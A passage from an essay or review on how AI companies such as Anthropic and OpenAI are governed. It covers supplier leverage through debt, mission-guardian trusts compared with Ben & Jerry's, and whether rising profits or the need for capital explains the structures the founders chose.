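A supplier can use its contracts with Anthropic to press for growth without holding a single vote. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The chipmaker Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. A company with such debts cannot easily afford a long pause. But Anthropic buys computing power from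 several large companies, so none of them has as much leverage over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

The theory explains the Altman episode well, but that episode is most of its evidence, and the chapter's account of what happened is admittedly speculative. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use seems a weak counterexample, because the contract that OpenAI then took was worth up to $200 million, while Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion. The government later tried to shut Anthropic out of defence work, which threatened to cost it far more, but Anthropic may not have foreseen that when it refused. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the "real test" comes when public benefit becomes costly.

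The chapter considers paying staff partly in shares that they receive only if the company meets safety goals, and suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's trust decide whether it has. This would work for problems that appear quickly, such as a biased product, but would do little about a danger that emerges ten years later. Such awards usually pay out after three years, and few researchers would agree to wait much longer. The company could instead pay staff in cash borrowed from investors who agree to forgo repayment if it keeps its mission, but hardly anyone lends tens of billions on those terms.

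### Guardians whom investors can remove

Fried and Idan Reiter object to mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees who can override investors for a social purpose. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they warn that guardians can harm both investors and the mission.

Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts followed, seven American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, according to Gioino. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

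Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats while Altman kept his. Fried prefers Anthropic's design because, when he and Reiter wrote, a supermajority of investors could end the trust. He expects trustees who know this to push the company in a certain direction without going too far.

That compromise is sensible for investors, but it means the trust can protect the public only until investors lose patience, and they would lose patience over a release that is both dangerous and extremely profitable. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the people whose patience matters are now the founders and employees. They may care more about safety than ordinary investors do, but many of them also have most of their wealth in the company.

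Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever given guardians power over investors in a for-profit structure: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. This narrow count leaves out Denmark's many foundation-owned companies. But the Danish foundations usually own a large stake in their companies, so they lose money when they make a costly decision. Anthropic's trustees lose no money from such a decision, which makes them more independent than a Danish foundation and perhaps less likely to keep investors' confidence. OpenAI's foundation is closer to the Danish model because it owns 26% of the company.

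### Rising profits or the need for capital?

OpenAI's history fits Glaeser and Shleifer's model. Its founders accepted a full ban on taking profit when they expected little, replaced it with a cap once the business looked promising, and gave up the cap when it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's founders already knew what a leading laboratory might be worth, and from the start chose a legal form that could pay out profits.

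The need for capital predicts the same sequence. OpenAI's founders concluded that they needed far more money to compete than donors would give, and OpenAI later said that even capped investments could not meet the cost. The sums have grown since. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has signed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The larger figure is about 21,000 times Musk's seed funding for OpenAI. Fried, too, thinks OpenAI never really chose its structure, because each step was the best it could do given the nonprofit it started from.

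Anthropic still needs investors, so it may not be able to limit what it pays to shareholders. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But its commitments for future computing are several times larger than its cash.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the founders' choices. Founders who wanted only cash would not pledge 80% of it to charity, and the need for capital does not explain why they would keep 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic's founders resemble the brewer who left his company to a foundation, except that they can still pursue their aims themselves. Separating the two explanations would require a developer that was very profitable but cheap to run. If its founders also avoided the nonprofit form, the need for capital could not be the reason.
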